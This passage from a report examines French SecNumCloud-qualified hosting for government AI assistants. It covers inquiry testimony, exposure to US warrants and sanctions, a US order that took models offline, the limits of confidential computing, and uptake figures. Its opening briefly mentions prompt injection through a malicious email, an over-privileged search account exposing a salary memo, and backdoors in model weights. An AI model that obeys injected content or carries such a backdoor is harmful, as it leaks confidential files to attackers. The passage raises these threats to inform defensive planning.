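The first five rows are true only if every part of the system, including the model, runs on the qualified service.

A qualified host doesn't stop the last three threats because they look normal from outside the application. The malicious email and the search account with too many rights from the earlier examples would expose the salary memo just as easily there. The host can make sure that nobody alters a weights file after the customer uploads it, but any backdoor already in the file would remain.

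ANSSI can't easily close this gap by adding a chapter on AI models to its requirements, because an auditor would have no dependable test to apply. Its director, Vincent Strubel, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 30 April 2026 that no method yet gives AI systems security guarantees comparable to those for ordinary software (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). When a model behaves strangely, investigators often can't tell an attack from a malfunction, and developers have to retrain the model rather than simply patch it.

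### What qualified clouds offer for AI

An organisation can rent GPUs and install a model itself, or it can use a managed service, where the provider runs the model and the customer's software sends it questions. French administrations already use managed models on qualified clouds. The inquiry's final report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), describes three services:

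- **Mistral on Outscale.** The ecological transition ministry uses the French company's models on Outscale's qualified infrastructure.
- **Albert API.** DINUM, the state's digital department, gives administrations access to a range of language models for more than a hundred uses. They run on qualified infrastructure or on Nubo, the tax administration's own cloud.
- **The state's AI assistant.** DINUM built this general chatbot for civil servants on Mistral's models, also in a qualified environment.

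The choice of models is narrow. DINUM's shared services rely on French and open-source models. Administrations that use GPT or Claude mostly reach them through American clouds such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS. The developers of these models mainly sell access rather than release the weights, so a French host can't simply install a copy.

Buyers should ask a host how many GPUs it can reserve for them, and whether its qualification covers both the GPUs and any managed model service. Cloud Temple, for instance, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that everything in its catalogue is either qualified or intended to be, so buyers still have to check each item.

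A narrow choice of models can weaken security. In a government survey of 1,867 civil servants in early 2026, 89% used AI at work, and 55% admitted using chatbots informally. The inquiry warned that this will continue as long as staff find the state's tools worse than free American ones. A qualified cloud doesn't protect a file that an employee has pasted into a personal account. An organisation may therefore be safer if it offers a better model on an ordinary cloud for non-sensitive work and keeps the qualified cloud for sensitive files.

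### When the model runs somewhere else

The ecological transition ministry does roughly this. It spent almost €1 million on a portal where staff can choose between Mistral on Outscale, GPT on Azure, Claude on AWS, and Perplexity. Suppose the ministry's assistant from the earlier examples had a similar menu, and an employee asked it about a confidential file. If the employee chose Mistral, the question and the retrieved passages would stay on the qualified cloud. Choosing GPT would send them to Microsoft's servers, which would have to decrypt them before the model could process them and might keep a copy.

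American authorities could then use a warrant to obtain the question and the passages, even though the original file never left the qualified host. The host hasn't broken any rule, because the ministry set up the connection itself.

The ecological transition ministry recommends Mistral for sensitive data, and Mistral accounts for more than 90% of the portal's spending on licences. But an employee in a hurry can ignore a recommendation. It would be better if the software blocked users from sending documents marked as sensitive to any model outside the qualified cloud.

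A model that runs elsewhere can also become unavailable. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. The government feared that attackers could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use. Anthropic disagreed that the evidence justified a recall. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company announced the return of Fable 5 on 30 June.

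The order also affected customers who had no contract with Anthropic. Vercel, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*. A French platform that sent questions to Fable 5 would also have lost access, however secure its own servers were. A host with its own copy of a model's weights could have kept running the model.

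The inquiry cites this episode, which it misdates to 12 July, as proof that the threat of a cut-off is real. The episode proves that the US government can cut off access within hours. It is weaker evidence that the government would do so to put pressure on Europe, because American customers also lost access to the models.

### Can an American host refuse to hand over data?

In 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to foreign authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux answered under oath, "No, I cannot guarantee it." His answer confirmed what the CLOUD Act already implied, but it wasn't evidence that Microsoft had handed over any such data.

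The Assemblée nationale's inquiry returned to the question in May 2026. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, said the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority, but had disclosed one European company's data in the past three years. Amazon said it had never given the US government business or government data stored outside the United States. When the deputies asked whether the companies would have to obey an order that a judge had upheld, only Google's representative gave a clear answer, which was yes.

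Microsoft's transparency reports raise doubts about its figure. They list one European company among the disclosures for each half of 2025. Unless it was the same company both times, there was more than one case.

Those disclosures also cover only businesses' content, such as emails and documents. They leave out the accounts of private individuals, as well as metadata, which can reveal who wrote to whom. For intelligence orders under FISA, US law lets companies publish only broad ranges. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received between 0 and 499 such orders for content, covering at least 33,500 accounts worldwide. Nobody outside the company and the US government can tell whether any of those accounts belonged to French officials.

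The evidence therefore suggests that American criminal investigators rarely obtain European companies' files this way. It contains almost no information about espionage, which is the bigger worry for a ministry.

ANSSI has described SecNumCloud's protection against such orders in both stronger and weaker terms. In its leaflet *Pourquoi et comment être qualifié SecNumCloud ?*, ANSSI promises guaranteed protection from non-European law, including the "exclusive application of European law". Strubel was more careful under oath, calling the qualification the highest level of guarantee available today and describing the host as subject "in priority" to European law. His description is more accurate, because a European host with a subsidiary abroad can still receive foreign orders there, as OVHcloud did in Canada.

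### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the US president ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations, at first against only its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. That May, news reports said Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. De Bilbao later told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that Microsoft had not cut off its services to the court.

Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one official lost a mailbox. It remains disputed whether the company closed the account and, if so, who decided to. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who is under the same sanctions, said Microsoft's position had changed over time.

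Guillou's case is better documented. Google confirmed to the inquiry that he can't open a Gmail account or use its office software, even for private use. So US sanctions can cut someone in Europe off from American digital services, whatever happened to Khan's mailbox. In October 2025 the court announced that it was moving from Microsoft to OpenDesk, a German open-source package.

A qualified email host would have had much less reason to cut off either man, because the sanctions bind American companies and their subsidiaries. But a European-owned company may still follow them. Guillou told the inquiry that two French insurance firms had stopped reimbursing his medical costs, although the payments had no link to the United States. An organisation whose staff might face sanctions should therefore have its contract require the host to keep serving those staff unless French or EU law forbids it.

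### The dispute over American technology

People who agree about the risk from American law disagree about services such as S3NS, which runs Google's software under Thales' control. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* presents the service as a way to get the performance of the cloud without giving up control of data. Critics say the service keeps France dependent on Google.

Strubel rejects the label "hybrid" for these services, because every qualified cloud uses some non-European technology, such as operating systems, databases or virtualisation software. ANSSI cares about who operates the service. Google has no role in running S3NS day to day, so it can't switch the service off.

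S3NS's French teams can read the source code of the updates they check. Strubel admitted that this can't reveal every flaw, but pointed out that Google's updates get far more scrutiny at S3NS than the Microsoft updates that install automatically on government computers.

The critics have a good case about updates, and Strubel largely concedes it. He said any cloud's security would deteriorate quickly if updates stopped for long, and that nobody has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology. When the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked how long a service could run without updates, Strubel didn't give a figure.

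DINUM described two separate aims to the Assemblée nationale inquiry: immunity from foreign law, and the state's ability to replace any component of its systems. S3NS serves the first aim well but does less for the second, because a ministry that builds its assistant with Google's own database and AI tools could struggle to move the assistant to another host.

Depending on a supplier can be expensive even if no government interferes. EDF, the state-owned power company, told the inquiry that it plans for three risks: spying under foreign law, a foreign government cutting off its suppliers, and a near-monopoly supplier suddenly raising its prices. SecNumCloud helps with the first two but doesn't limit prices. EDF signed contracts with both S3NS and Bleu in 2025, so it evidently thinks the benefits outweigh the risk of a price increase.

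A ministry mainly worried about an American warrant can reasonably choose S3NS. If it wants to be able to change hosts in ten years, it should build its assistant from open-source parts that several hosts can run. This applies to French hosts too, because they can also lock in their customers.

Some officials think even a French host is too great a dependency. General Marc Boget, who runs the digital agency for the police and gendarmerie, told the inquiry that no SecNumCloud service can match the security of systems that gendarmes operate in their own barracks. Self-hosting is the right standard for undercover officers' addresses, but few organisations have the staff to do it.

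### Why confidential computing is not a substitute

American providers also argue that they can't hand over data they can't read. Ordinary encryption doesn't make the data unreadable to them, because the decryption key has to be in the cloud whenever the assistant reads a file.

Confidential computing is meant to solve this problem. It uses a protected area called an enclave, which other software on the same machine can't read:

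1. The customer starts a virtual machine inside an enclave.
2. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that stays in the hardware, out of reach of the host's software.
3. The processor produces a signed report containing a hash of the code in the enclave. This is called remote attestation.
4. The customer checks that the signature belongs to a genuine processor and that the hash matches the expected code. Only then does the customer's system release the key to its files.
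5. The processor decrypts the data inside the enclave, works on it, and encrypts it again before returning it to memory.

If all this works, an administrator who copies the machine's memory gets only scrambled data.

ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that confidential computing alone isn't enough to meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, which contains the protections against foreign law. ANSSI bases this conclusion on who the attacker is.

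| Attacker | What confidential computing adds |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | A useful extra layer on top of normal separation |
| A dishonest administrator at the host | Some protection, if the customer sets it up expertly |
| Someone with physical access to the server | No dependable protection, because processor makers exclude physical attacks from their security targets |
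| The processor's maker, or a state that can coerce it | None, because the maker's keys underpin the whole system |

Confidential computing is sold mainly as protection against a dishonest administrator, but ANSSI finds that protection weak in practice. The cloud provider usually supplies the first code that runs in a confidential virtual machine. Customers can't inspect or replace all of it, so they can't verify every step from start-up to the application. A gap in these checks could let an administrator add code that leaks the data.

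The host also controls everything around the enclave. It can interrupt a program at chosen moments to change what it does, or watch its activity for patterns that reveal secrets. Researchers have regularly broken enclave protections over the past ten years, and no product has a security certification for this kind of remote use. The host can also turn off the machine, so confidential computing does not protect against a cut-off.

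ANSSI describes an enclave as covering only the main processor and its memory, but large models run mostly on GPUs. Before relying on a "confidential" AI service, a customer should therefore ask whether the protection extends to the GPU and how to verify it.

Microsoft and Amazon told the inquiry that their designs make it technically impossible for them to obtain the data. These designs offer good protection against a curious employee, but less convincing protection against a court or an intelligence agency, because the company subject to the order also controls the building, the servers and the start-up code. It's uncertain whether an American judge would order a provider to weaken its own system, but a ministry shouldn't rely on a judge refusing to do so.

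ANSSI still recommends switching on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available and considers them a net benefit in most cases. They may be most valuable on a qualified cloud. As Strubel explained, SecNumCloud relies on the host to protect data against everyone else, and confidential computing makes it harder for the host's own staff to misuse that trust.

### Price and slow uptake

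There were still only 17 qualified services, from 10 operators, in June 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale inquiry. The shortage was worst in finished software, where only three suppliers had qualified by February. This matters for AI because many AI tools come as finished online software. The social affairs, justice and culture ministries use Microsoft's online office suite under exemptions, on the grounds that no qualified alternative is ready.

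Price has also deterred buyers. The education ministry chose the American company Salesforce for Virtuo, a system that manages staff recruitment and training. It received two bids and rejected the only one with a qualified service, without analysing it, because the price exceeded the contract's budget. ANSSI and the CNIL both gave negative opinions on the choice. The national auditors at the Cour des comptes wrote in *Les enjeux de souveraineté des systèmes d'information civils de l'État* (2025), as quoted by the inquiry, that the ministry had put better staff management ahead of the sovereignty rules, whose risk "could seem less tangible".

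The inquiry's evidence on hosting contains no reliable figure for the average extra cost of a qualified cloud. Inserm, the medical research institute, nearly doubled its email bill by choosing hosting in France over Microsoft's cloud, but that is a single case and may not involve a qualified service. The social affairs ministries say they use ordinary clouds to save money whenever the data allows it. Qualified services made up less than 20% of the €6 million they reported spending on cloud in 2024.

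Strubel accepts that European options will probably cost more and perform differently, but calls the extra cost a worthwhile investment. That may be true for data that a foreign intelligence agency would want, but he offers no figures to support the claim for other data.

Uptake depends on which buyers one counts:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Central government cloud orders through UGAP that went to SecNumCloud-qualified suppliers, 2025 | 49.7% |
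| State operators that ordered any cloud service through UGAP, 2024 | 14% |
| Share of all UGAP cloud orders that went to the big American providers, 2022 | 45% |
| The same share, 2025 | 25% |
| Share of France Travail's cloud spending that went to three American suppliers, 2025 | 83% |

The 49.7% is much higher than the 26% reported earlier for qualified services in 2025, partly because the 26% includes every public buyer that used UGAP. The 49.7% also counts orders by supplier, and a qualified supplier may sell unqualified services too, so the share of orders for qualified hosting could be lower.

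France Travail, the public employment agency, holds personal data on jobseekers but believes that article 31 doesn't cover the data it keeps with these suppliers. Budget rules also discourage operators from moving to the cloud, because buying servers counts as investment, renting cloud services counts as running costs, and operators can't shift money between the two.

Some state systems don't comply with article 31 even though their hosts are French. Place, the government purchasing platform, handles data that needs a qualified host but runs on an unqualified one. The agency responsible moved it there in 2019, when a qualified service would have required a major redesign, and now aims to switch to a qualified host by mid-2027. The inquiry also lists the software that processes emergency housing requests, a real system similar to the earlier example of a ministry that must use a qualified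 host.

Most government systems still run on the state's own machines, so low spending on qualified clouds doesn't mean that the rest of the state's data is with American providers. The interior ministry and the tax administration have built clouds that other ministries can use, but the auditors found them underused, according to AASSDN's *Souveraineté* (2025), an opinion article. If a ministry finds qualified hosts too expensive for its AI assistant, a state cloud with enough GPUs would be the first alternative to investigate.

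The heads of Outscale and OVHcloud told the inquiry that the SecNumCloud rule has steered public buyers towards French suppliers. Both companies sell qualified services and benefit from the rule, but the American share has fallen since 2022, which supports their claim. American providers' sales through UGAP still rose from €12.9 million in 2024 to €21.7 million in 2025, although a single €7 million AWS order accounts for most of the increase.

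Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that the inquiry wants private companies to move their sensitive data to qualified services immediately. With only ten operators and so little finished software, most companies couldn't do that without giving up tools they depend on. They should start with the files a foreign government or competitor would most like to read, and compare qualified services for the rest when each contract comes up for renewal.
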